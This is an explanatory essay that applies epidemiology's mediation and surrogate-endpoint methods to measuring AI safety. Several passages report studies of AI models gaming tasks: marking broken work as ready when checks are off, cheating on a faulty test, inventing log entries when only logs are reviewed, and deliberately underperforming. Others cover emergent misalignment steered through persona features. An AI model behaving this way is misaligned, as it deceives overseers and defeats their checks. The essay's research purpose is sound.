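The proportion mediated includes the last two parts, because they come from deception that risky training caused. It excludes the 0.032, because those reports would have been deceptive anyway. Eliminating deception would also prevent that harm, so the proportion eliminated includes all three parts. *Targeting continuity of care and polypharmacy to reduce drug–drug interaction* uses the same sum to estimate how much of the effect of continuous care would disappear under a policy that fixed the number of drugs patients take.

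The two shares are equal when there is no interaction, which may be why people confuse them. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns that an indirect effect of 50% does not mean that blocking the intermediate variable would prevent 50% of the cases. Its example is hormone therapy, breast cancer and mammography. The controlled effect is what the therapy would do if every woman had a mammogram, which a government could try as a policy. The natural effect is what it would do if every woman had the mammograms she would have had without the therapy, which no government could arrange because nobody knows what each woman would have done.

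Naimi et al. (2014) list the ambiguous policy meaning of natural effects as one of three problems with interpreting them, although Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* had presented them as having broader policy uses. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* adds that an experiment could in principle measure a controlled effect but not a natural one. Researchers can report both shares, as *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* does. In that study, the exposure is earlier use of HIV drugs, the mediator is drug resistance, and the outcome is treatment failure. To estimate the proportion eliminated, the researchers imagined giving every patient a fully active combination of drugs.

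Even the 81% needs careful reading, because it is a share of the effect of risky training and not of all harm. A company that already uses risky training would want to compare its options like this:

| What the company does | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.070 | |
| Returns deception from 50% to 40% | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| Halves deception to 25% | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Eliminates deception | 0.020 | 0.050 |
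| Stops risky training | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Does both of the last two | 0.010 | 0.060 |

Eliminating deception cuts harm by 71%, almost as much as stopping risky training does. If the company can only undo the increase in deception that risky training caused, harm falls by just 0.010, which equals the natural indirect effect. The value of controlling deception therefore depends on how far the company can reduce it, and few intermediate variables can be reduced to zero.

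### Why randomising the training is not enough

So far we have treated the numbers in the example's first table as effects. In real data they would be observed frequencies, and a confounder could have produced some of the differences between them.

Suppose the company assigns risky training at random, so that a simple comparison gives the training's total effect. Deception is still not assigned at random. Imagine that deception does no harm, but half the tasks are hard, and hard tasks make both deception and harm more likely. Harm occurs in 10% of hard tasks and 2% of easy ones, and models given the risky training deceive in 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones. Among these models' reports, 8.4% of the deceptive ones lead to harm, against 3.6% of the honest ones. Deception therefore appears to more than double the risk, even though the training was randomised and eliminating deception would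 prevent no harm.

VanderWeele describes a randomised trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression, but the patients who received it also took more antidepressants. If the drugs explained the whole benefit, doctors could drop the therapy and help patients to keep taking their antidepressants. A conventional analysis seemed to show that antidepressants made depression worse. The people who took them were almost certainly in more difficult circumstances, such as a bereavement or a failing relationship. This confounding was strong enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. Prentice's criteria, a well-known set of tests for surrogates, have a similar weakness because they also adjust for the intermediate variable.

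Estimating some of these effects requires an analyst to assume more than estimating others. For each effect, the analyst must have measured and adjusted for all the common causes in the right-hand column.

| Effect | Common causes to adjust for |
|---|---|
| Total | Of training and harm |
| Controlled direct | Of training and harm, and of deception and harm |
| Natural direct and indirect | Of training and harm, of deception and harm, and of training and deception |

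Natural effects also require that training does not affect any common cause of deception and harm. This condition is a serious problem for AI because risky training might make a model more capable, and greater capability might lead to both more deception and more harm. Ignoring capability leaves it as a confounder, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the effect of training. Special methods can still estimate the controlled direct effect in this situation, but natural effects generally require much stronger assumptions. VanderWeele adds that the condition becomes less plausible as more time passes between the cause and the mediator. Natural effects also combine two incompatible situations, since E[Y(1, M(0))] is the expected harm after risky training with the report that would have existed without that training. Naimi et al. discuss the "cross-world" assumptions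 this requires.

Analysts can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. VanderWeele describes a method with two inputs. One, γ, is the largest factor by which the confounder could multiply the risk of harm among riskily trained models whose reports are alike. The other, λ, is the largest factor by which it could be more common among riskily trained models than among the rest, again comparing like reports. The confounder can then distort the estimates by a factor of at most

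```
B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)
```

In the example, the natural direct effect multiplies the risk by 0.060 / 0.018, or 3.3. If γ and λ are both 2, B is 1.33, and the true ratio could be as low as 2.5. Both would have to be about 6 for the hidden confounder to account for the entire direct effect. The method assumes that training does not affect the hidden confounder, so it would not apply to capability in the case above.

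Poor measurement causes a different bias. If a detector misses deceptive reports at random, the link between deception and harm looks weaker than it is, and the analysis typically understates the indirect effect and overstates the direct one. VanderWeele notes that this pattern is guaranteed only under certain conditions, including the absence of an interaction. The errors also would not be random if a model hid its most dangerous lies best, so the direction of the bias in AI data may be unclear.

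### Obesity and well-defined interventions

"Eliminating deception" is ambiguous because a company could attempt it by retraining the model, changing its instructions or checking every report. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised this problem in a well-known article on obesity. Many studies had estimated how many deaths come from a high body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Hernán and Taubman argued that these estimates were ill-defined because diet and exercise could bring a person to the same BMI but leave them with different risks of death. An observational study doesn't record how each person reached a BMI of 20, so researchers can't use it to predict what would happen if other people were brought to that BMI.

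*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes a view on which nobody can meaningfully attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without having a specific intervention in mind, because the effect of lowering weight depends on how people lower it.

The same difficulty affects the worked example. Eliminating deception reduces the chance of harm from 0.070 to 0.020 only if honest reports after risky training still carry a risk of 0.02. Suppose the retraining that eliminates deception also makes models less careful and raises that risk to 0.05. The chance of harm then falls only to 0.050, a reduction of 0.020 instead of 0.050.

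Other researchers have objected to Hernán and Taubman's argument. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that it would rule out high cholesterol, high blood pressure and the BRCA1 gene variants that predispose women to breast cancer as causes, although epidemiologists have successfully studied all of them as causes. The *Educational note* on types of causes adds that a study of obesity looks much like a study of exercise. In both, researchers follow people from age 20, record their weight or exercise, and adjust for confounders in nearly the same way.

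Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, makes the most fundamental objection. He separates the effect of a state from the effect of the means people use to change it. He defines the effect of obesity as what would follow if nature altered a person's body fat by the smallest possible intervention and left everything else alone. Any side effects of diet and exercise therefore count as effects of diet and exercise, not of obesity. He compares obesity to tyre pressure, which a driver can change only by changing something else, such as the amount of air, yet everyone accepts that pressure affects how bumpy the ride is.

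Pearl also argues that the effect of a state is useful to know even when nobody can change the state directly. Governments can't simply stop people from smoking, but they can restrict advertising or raise taxes. If smoking had no effect on cancer, none of these measures would prevent cancer by reducing smoking, and nobody would have to test them one by one. VanderWeele proposed a compromise in which a hypothetical intervention counts if the state of the universe and the laws of nature would determine its outcome. Pearl objects that this still leaves the status of obesity open, because nature's own interventions might have side effects too. Zoh, Yu and colleagues (2023) complain in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* that obesity researchers still regularly conflate different meanings of "cause".

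Pearl's argument is useful for ruling out variables. If deception had no effect on harm, a company could ignore every proposal whose only benefit was to reduce deception. Hernán and Taubman's argument matters more once a variable has an effect and a company must choose how to change it. Pearl accepts that real interventions have side effects, so he would also want the company to estimate the effect of the particular method. The method can determine the result, as it did with the anti-inflammatory drugs canakinumab and ziltivekimab. Whether anyone can reduce deception in an AI system without changing anything else is a separate problem.

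### Changing features inside a model

AI researchers can copy a model, change one internal variable in the copy, and run both on the same question, which epidemiologists can't do with people. This comes close to Pearl's minimal intervention, and the researchers, rather than circumstances, set the value of the mediator.

The clearest examples concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. After training on the incorrect car maintenance advice, the model could respond to a request for quick ways to make money with a suggestion to rob a bank.

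The OpenAI researchers looked for the mediator with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and took the 1,000 that had increased the most. They then "steered" the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activity while it wrote. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the badly trained versions. The researchers measured misalignment with 44 questions and an AI grader, and limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

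Different features matter for different kinds of bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. A team that chose which feature to control by looking only at illegal recommendations could miss the cause of the factual errors.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on four smaller models that anyone can download, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After they trained the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, between 17% and 35% of the answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. They selected 126 features as likely causes, and 25 of these produced misalignment when strengthened. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so the result is not just a side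 effect of disturbing the model.

How much a feature increased during bad training did not predict how well it worked for steering. A large increase makes a feature a sign of bad training, but only the steering experiment can show whether changing the feature also changes the model's behaviour. Even a feature that causes misalignment may not be useful for reversing it. In two of the models, the features that most strongly induced misalignment did not consistently restore good behaviour across the three subjects.

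Some other features worked very well. These are results for models trained on bad medical advice, where the researchers strengthened a feature that the training had suppressed:

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned after good advice | After bad advice | After bad advice, with steering | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 0.42% | 22.92% | 1.67% | 94% |
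| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 0.00% | 20.74% | 2.50% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 0.00% | 27.50% | 1.25% | 95% |

The last column is calculated from the other percentages, assuming that steering would leave the well-trained models near zero. It resembles the proportion eliminated rather than the proportion mediated, because steering changes a feature by an amount the researchers choose, which can be far more than the training changed it. In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a "harmful jailbreak persona" produced misalignment in 62% of answers, whereas the bad training never produced more than 35%. To find out how much of the training's effect passes through a feature, researchers would have to set it in the well-trained model to the level it has in the badly trained one.

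The shares overlap, as they did for smoking and alcohol. In Gemma 2, weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations also brought misalignment close to 1%, so two separate features each appear to account for nearly all of it. The figures probably overstate the effect, since they come from the most successful of the many features and strengths tested.

Developers could use a feature without steering it, by inspecting a model more closely when the feature becomes more active. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also mention 2025 work by Chen and others on "persona vectors", which identifies similar directions in a model's activity without sparse autoencoders.

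None of these experiments measured real harm. Their outcome is a score that another AI model gives to at most a few dozen answers per question, so they establish one link in the causal chain but do not test the later ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a much larger change, leaving out the later stages of training. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. It then added *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers, and compared the resulting models with the finished products. The two sets of models had similar rates of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals, cheating on a programming task and bad decisions in moral dilemmas. The team concluded that pretraining and fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour,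 and that fine-tuning is a good place to intervene. The comparison shows that the total effect of the later stages, as Google currently runs them, is small. It does not rule out a large effect from different later stages, and the team warns against applying the result to other companies' models.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also change what a model believes by changing what it reads. In 2026, a group used this method to study *task gaming*, in which a model only appears to have completed a task. In their most realistic test, they asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a web dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance, and to undo its changes if it failed. The model could see that the automatic test for speed and appearance was temporarily switched off.

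In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the dashboard's appearance and marked the work as ready. In one of these runs, it wrote in its reasoning that nothing would check the appearance. To find out whether this belief caused the cheating, the researchers returned to a point just before the decision and let the model continue many times. When they inserted a notice that the test was working again, the cheating disappeared. A notice that the test was still switched off made little difference, so merely reminding the model about the test did not explain the effect.

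This is a well-defined intervention with a proper control, but the result does not hold for all task gaming. In another run, heavy load on the computer had made the speed measurements unreliable, and the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that its work would be fast enough on a better machine. Without the notice that the test was working again, it wrongly marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 continuations. With the notice, it did so in 55 of 57, reasoning that it could try again if the test failed. The same notice eliminated the bad behaviour in one run and did not reduce it in the other, although the two runs would have looked much the same to an outside observer.

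Changing the reward had a large effect in a simpler test. The researchers asked DeepSeek to write a program that identifies prime numbers, but one of the six checks wrongly required the program to say that 7 is not prime. The model was more than ten times as likely to cheat when it got credit only for passing all six checks as when it could get partial credit. Giving the model a way to ask the user a question reduced cheating from 12.2% to 0.4%. Both changes are easy to try because they alter the situation and not the model's character, though the researchers admit that the test was contrived.

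The model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to causes. Just before cheating, DeepSeek sometimes wrote sentences such as "Wait, I just want to pass." The researchers repeatedly replaced five of these sentences with alternatives and found that the originals raised the rate of cheating by an average of only 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1 to 11). Someone reading the reasoning would probably have taken the stated desire to be the cause.

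Changing oversight can also change how a model cheats. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number by guessing, and it could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. When the researchers told it that a grader would review all its commands, it cheated much less. When they said that the grader would review only its log of guesses, it cheated in 45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98 before. In 26 of those 45 runs, it invented log entries. Averaging the two interventions as "more oversight" would understate how much the first reduced cheating and obscure the false records that the second produced.

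Comparing models would not have revealed any of this. Across 20 models, those that invented instructions for a non-existent program also tended to cheat more in the test with the faulty check. A general tendency to bluff could explain the correlation, but so could a confounder, such as how hard each developer works to prevent both problems.

People can still dispute a model's motives after a decisive experiment. *Why did my model do that?* examines why DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately do badly on a test. The researchers changed the wording of the task and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of this behaviour, and that there was little evidence of a desire for self-preservation. A critic disagreed about o3, citing earlier, more detailed experiments that also varied the consequences for the model. Both sets of results could be right.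 If o3 deliberately does badly only when the instructions are unclear and the consequences matter to it, then either clarifying the instructions or removing the consequences would eliminate the behaviour.

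## Checking whether changes in a measure predict changes in harm

The final measure in the experiments on model features and beliefs was either a score from an AI grader or the number of runs in which the model cheated. A safety team still has to find out whether improving such a measure reduces harm. Drug regulators face the same problem when a company seeks approval for a drug because it improves a surrogate. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list dozens of methods statisticians have developed since 1989 to check surrogates. Most of the early ones use data from a single trial, while the approach now common in cancer research compares many trials.

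### Checks within a single trial

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the earliest formal criteria in 1989. By his definition, a variable S is a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment Z affects S is also a valid way to test whether Z affects the outcome. He turned this definition into conditions on the hazard λ, the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it.

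```
λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)     treatment adds no information once S is known
λ(t | S)    ≠ λ(t)         S predicts the outcome
```

Under Prentice's criteria, blood pressure can be a surrogate for stroke only if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of stroke whether or not they took the drug. Prentice also required that any effect of the treatment on the surrogate should change the average risk of the outcome.

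Researchers usually apply these conditions as four checks, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* does for multiple sclerosis. The treatment must significantly improve both the outcome and the surrogate, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must no longer be statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A poor surrogate can pass the last check because the trial had too few patients to detect the remaining effect. But taken literally, the condition requires the treatment's entire effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". The checks also need a trial with enough outcomes to show that the treatment works, and nobody has such a trial for severe AI harm.

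In 1992, Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a number, the *proportion explained*:

```
proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for S) / (total effect)
```

Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients, and the figure falls to 8 after adjustment for blood pressure. The proportion explained is 1 − 8/20, or 60%. This value can fall outside the range 0–100%. If the drug also causes some strokes by another route, the adjusted analysis might show 5 extra strokes instead of 8 fewer, making the proportion explained 125%. It is also unstable when the total effect is small, because the formula divides by that effect. Hidden confounders of the surrogate and the outcome distort it just as they distort mediation analysis. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, note that causal methods can estimate how much of an effect a surrogate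 carries, but only with assumptions that nobody can test.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin took a different approach in 2002. Their definition concerns the patients whose surrogate would be the same with the treatment, S(1), as without it, S(0). A *principal surrogate* is one for which the treatment has no effect on the outcome in these patients either:

```
E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = s] = 0     for every value s
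```

Frangakis and Rubin called this condition causal necessity, and they also required the surrogate to predict the outcome well in future studies. The definition avoids comparing patients who have the same surrogate for different reasons. But nobody observes both S(1) and S(0) for the same patient, so researchers can't tell which patients belong in the group. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that criteria based on the joint effects in individuals could not be assessed "even with infinitely many randomized trials".

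AI researchers can repeat a request after changing the model, so they can observe the surrogate with and without the change, apart from the randomness in the model's answers. But they can't let the same user act on both answers and compare the consequences, so they observe the outcome of only one.

### Comparing effects across many trials

In a single trial, almost any variable that the treatment changes can look like a perfect surrogate. Suppose a drug lowers some blood protein by 2 units and prevents 10 strokes. Multiplying the change in the protein by 5 then gives the number of strokes prevented. Margueritte and colleagues show that such a multiplier exists under mild assumptions for any single variable that the treatment affects. Only trials of other drugs can show whether 5 is the right multiplier for them.

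Marc Buyse and other statisticians therefore proposed in 2000 to treat each trial as one data point. Trial i provides an estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αi, and of its effect on the outcome, βi. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that a straight-line relationship with α accounts for:

```
R²(trial) = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β))
```

This value measures *trial-level surrogacy*: 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means that it does not predict it at all. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients' surrogate values predict their own outcomes, which researchers can check in any group of patients, even without a trial. Analysts can also calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a benefit. Lassere and colleagues could not find this threshold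 for blood pressure and death.

The method needs many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and its results may not apply to a drug that works in a new way. A high R² does not prove that the surrogate causes the outcome, as Buyse and colleagues stress. It can justify using a variable as a surrogate for similar treatments, but someone who wants to change the outcome by changing the variable with a new method needs further evidence.

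### Two cancer surrogates

Many patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. In some, the tissue removed at surgery contains no remaining invasive cancer, which is called a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues discuss an analysis by Cortazar and others of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events such as relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.51). Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on the rate of complete response barely predicted its effect on event-free survival (R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.25).

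Critics replied that 12 trials were too few, that the treatments differed greatly and that the analysis mixed several molecular types of breast cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact figure. Some critics also argued that the strong relationship among patients was enough to make complete response a surrogate, but Buyse and colleagues reject this. Direct effects, confounders and later treatment decisions can all make the relationship among patients differ from the relationship between treatment effects, so evidence about patients cannot replace missing evidence about treatments.

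Later work found much the same pattern. *Breast Cancer Patient’s Outcomes after Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy and Surgery* cites an analysis of 36 trials with an even stronger relationship among patients (hazard ratio 0.37), and another in which treatments' effects on complete response were only weakly associated with their effects on survival. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports no correlation between the two effects in rectal cancer. *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* gives a trial-level R² of 0.10 from 12 lung cancer trials. The lung result is less informative because the treatments compared differed by at most 10 percentage points in their rates of complete response, so even a good surrogate might have had a low R².

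Doctors can still use complete response to choose treatment after surgery. They can give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours did not disappear, and the KATHERINE trial tested this approach.

Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate. Buyse and colleagues examined it in patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with high levels of a growth-promoting protein, who received drugs against that protein after surgery. They used 8 trials with 21,480 patients. The correlation with overall survival among patients was 0.90, and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), excluding one outlying trial. It took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using disease-free survival could roughly halve the length of a trial.

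Someone who only compared patients with one another would have approved both surrogates. AI developers are in a similar position when they know that models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents but have not checked whether the changes that raise the scores also reduce incidents.

### A valid surrogate can expire

In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers have used progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. An analysis of 10 trials with 1,744 patients gave an R² of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00). Those trials took place when patients whose cancer progressed could receive only treatments based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy drug. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68).

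The two intervals do not overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Buyse and colleagues attribute it to the better treatments that patients could now receive after progression. What happened between progression and death had changed, although the surrogate's definition and the way doctors measured it had stayed the same.

A measure of AI behaviour could become outdated in the same way. Suppose companies find that reducing deceptive reports reliably reduces damage, and then introduce independent checks that catch most false reports. Further reductions in deception would then prevent less damage than the old data predict. If companies later dropped the checks to save money, reductions in deception could prevent more damage than data collected with the checks in place would predict. A validation study should therefore record the safeguards in place, and companies should repeat the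 study when those safeguards change.

### From drug trials to AI product changes

Schultzberg applies trial-level surrogacy to AI products by treating each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, as one trial. His running example is an AI agent that answers customer support requests. The surrogate is the share of sampled replies that an AI judge rates as correct. The outcome is the share of requests that the agent resolves without passing the customer to a human and without the customer coming back within seven days. A randomised experiment on users (an A/B test) can measure the outcome, but a company would like to skip the experiment when the judge's scores are convincing enough.

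He distinguishes four kinds of evidence that people offer for the validity of a test:

| Level | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Output | The AI judge's verdict and a human's verdict on the same answer |
| Cross-system | The test's ranking of different models and people's preferences |
| Unit | The score and the outcome for the same user, as in Prentice's criteria |
| Trial | The change in score and the change in outcome, across many product changes |

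Developers usually provide evidence at the output and cross-system levels, but the decision to release a change depends on evidence at the trial level. Schultzberg proves that a measure can succeed at the unit level and fail at the trial level, or the reverse. In one of his constructed cases, the score carries the whole effect of every change, but a higher score means a better outcome for half of the changes and a worse one for the other half. Prentice's main condition holds in this case, yet the size of a gain in the score does not predict whether the outcome will improve. In another case, every change improves the score and the outcome by exactly the same amount, but Prentice's condition fails because each user's score is measured with noise.

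**Noise in both effects.** A company never sees the true effects, only estimates from a limited number of test questions and users. In the running example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise in measuring them has a variance of 1, so 4/5 of the observed variance is real. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and so does the noise, so only half of that observed variance is real. If the true R² is 0.6, the company will see

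```
0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24
```

and might discard a useful test. Schultzberg's remedy is to subtract the known noise variances before calculating R². He simulated sets of 200 past changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both effects. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

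The correction assumes that the errors in the two effects are independent. If a company scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the outcome, the errors may be correlated. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.60 appeared as 0.86 on average.

An AI judge can introduce a different error, which more test questions do not reduce. Suppose the new version's style lowers the share of good answers the judge recognises from 90% to 87%. In the running example, this makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25 points. A judge that was too generous to the new style could hide a real loss.

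**Ship, test or kill.** Schultzberg's rule sorts each new change by its gain in score. A large enough gain means that the company can release the change without an experiment ("ship"), a large enough loss means that it should drop the change ("kill"), and anything in between goes to an A/B test. If the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, the threshold for shipping is

```
s* = μS + (z·√v − μY) × A / C

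μS = 0.5     average effect on the score, in points
μY = 0.05    average effect on the outcome, in points
A  = 4 + 1 = 5                      variance of the observed score effects
C  = √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465      covariance of the true effects
v  = 0.09 − C²/A = 0.0468           uncertainty left about the outcome
z  = 1.645                          for a 5% risk
```

which gives

```
s* = 0.5 + (1.645 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 ≈ 3.8
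```

A change must therefore raise the score by about 3.8 points before the risk that it fails to improve the outcome falls to 5%. The threshold is high because each extra point on the score predicts an extra gain of only 0.09 points in resolved requests. At the threshold, the predicted gain is 0.36 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The company could release only 7% of changes and reject 2.5% without an experiment, so it would still have to run experiments on about 90%. If it accepted a 10% risk, the threshold would fall to 2.9 points, and it could release 14% and reject 6%.

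A safety team would probably want a much lower risk. With the same figures, a 1% risk requires a gain of 5.4 points, which only about 1.5% of changes would achieve. The calculation also relies heavily on assuming a normal distribution. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes came from a group in which the score and the outcome were only weakly linked. Of the changes released under the rule, 26% failed to improve the outcome, although he had set the limit at 10%. The rule also counts every failure equally, whether the change slightly reduces the share of resolved requests or causes a disaster.

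The calculation assumes that the next change resembles the past ones. Combining different kinds of change can produce a high R² even when the score doesn't predict the outcome within any of them. Schultzberg describes two groups in which the score is unrelated to the outcome, but because one group has higher averages on both, combining them gives an R² of 0.81. In a more realistic simulation, one group resembled small prompt edits and had an R² of 0.72, the other resembled replacements of the whole model and had an R² of 0.02, and the combined R² was 0.27. When he applied the rule based on the combined data to the second group with a 5% limit, 10.6% of the released changes failed to improve the outcome.

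He regards comparisons between different AI models as the extreme case of this mistake. A newer model may score better on a safety test and also cause fewer incidents because its developer improved many things at once. That would not show that a small change aimed at raising the test score reduces incidents.

Company records can also be selective. If a company ran experiments only on changes that had passed an earlier check, its records cover a narrow range of scores, and subtracting the usual amount of noise can remove too much. In Schultzberg's example, this makes a true R² of 0.6 appear to be 1. AI developers have a related problem because they observe real-world outcomes only for the models they release.

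Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After he removed unsuitable tests, 183 remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Both effects were fairly precise: 93% of the variance in the ratings and 74% of the variance in clicks was real rather than noise. But the corrected R² was 0.023. At a 10% risk, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline still needed an A/B test under the rule.

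This example shows that a precise measure can be a useless surrogate. It is weak evidence about AI tests in general, because Schultzberg deliberately compared clarity with clicks, and a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one. The example also shows that the rule fails safely when the relationship is weak, because it then requires an experiment, but no such experiment is available for a catastrophe.

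### What could count as a set of trials for AI safety

To copy the cancer analyses, a safety team would need a list of past interventions, such as new training methods or monitors, with the effect of each on the measure and on severe harm. The list would have almost no entries for severe harm. Suppose that a severe failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and that an intervention halves the rate. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 470 million conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dozens of severe failures would occur during the experiment, and it would provide only one data point for estimating R².

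The measure itself is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, who cites the medical work on surrogates, calculates how many test prompts a model must pass before the result counts as real evidence. Let p be the failure rate of an unsafe model, and suppose that a safe model fails half as often. To double the odds that the model is the safe one, the number of prompts without a failure must be about

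```
n ≈ 0.69 / (p × 0.5)
```

For a failure rate of 1%, that is 138 prompts, fewer than the 520 in AdvBench, a common test set. For a rate of one in 10 million, it is about 14 million. Kaur still considers it possible to test for rare failures, because a skilled attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence in one attempt as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do at a failure rate of one in 1,000. These calculations only concern whether a model will fail under test conditions. Kaur notes that a proxy also has to predict the real outcome in the population where people will use it.

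Existing safety benchmarks offer little evidence of that kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows that a short test can reproduce the results of a full benchmark, but warns that this does not show the benchmark predicts safety in use. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five benchmarks and finds that their scores depend on the testing procedure as well as on the model. A set of trials would therefore have to use the same procedure throughout, or changes in the procedure would look like effects of the interventions.

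OpenAI has come closest to assembling one, with milder misbehaviour as the outcome. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they used the same graders on its real conversations. They did this for several GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use.

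The simulation's predictions and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which. Testing whether the simulation predicts changes in these rates is closer to the trial-level question of whether changes in a measure predict changes in harm. Where the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

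For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, but a company doesn't know before the release which categories will change. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a mild form of deception in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

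This is still a small set of trials. It covers a few releases from one company, and the 20 categories within a release are not independent trials because they all come from the same model. Even Schultzberg's simulated company, which had 100 past changes to learn from, exceeded its risk limit in a fifth of cases. The same graders produced both the predictions and the real rates, so neither includes any kind of misbehaviour that the graders consistently overlook. Developers could get more data points by training many variants of a model, but they would have to let real users try those variants to learn the outcomes.

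Evidence for the next step, from common misbehaviour to severe harm, is only suggestive. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an AI judge to look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to ordinary public conversations, most of them short and two to three years old. They compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to probe for high-stakes misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. The rankings were almost identical for the 11 models in both (correlation 0.97).

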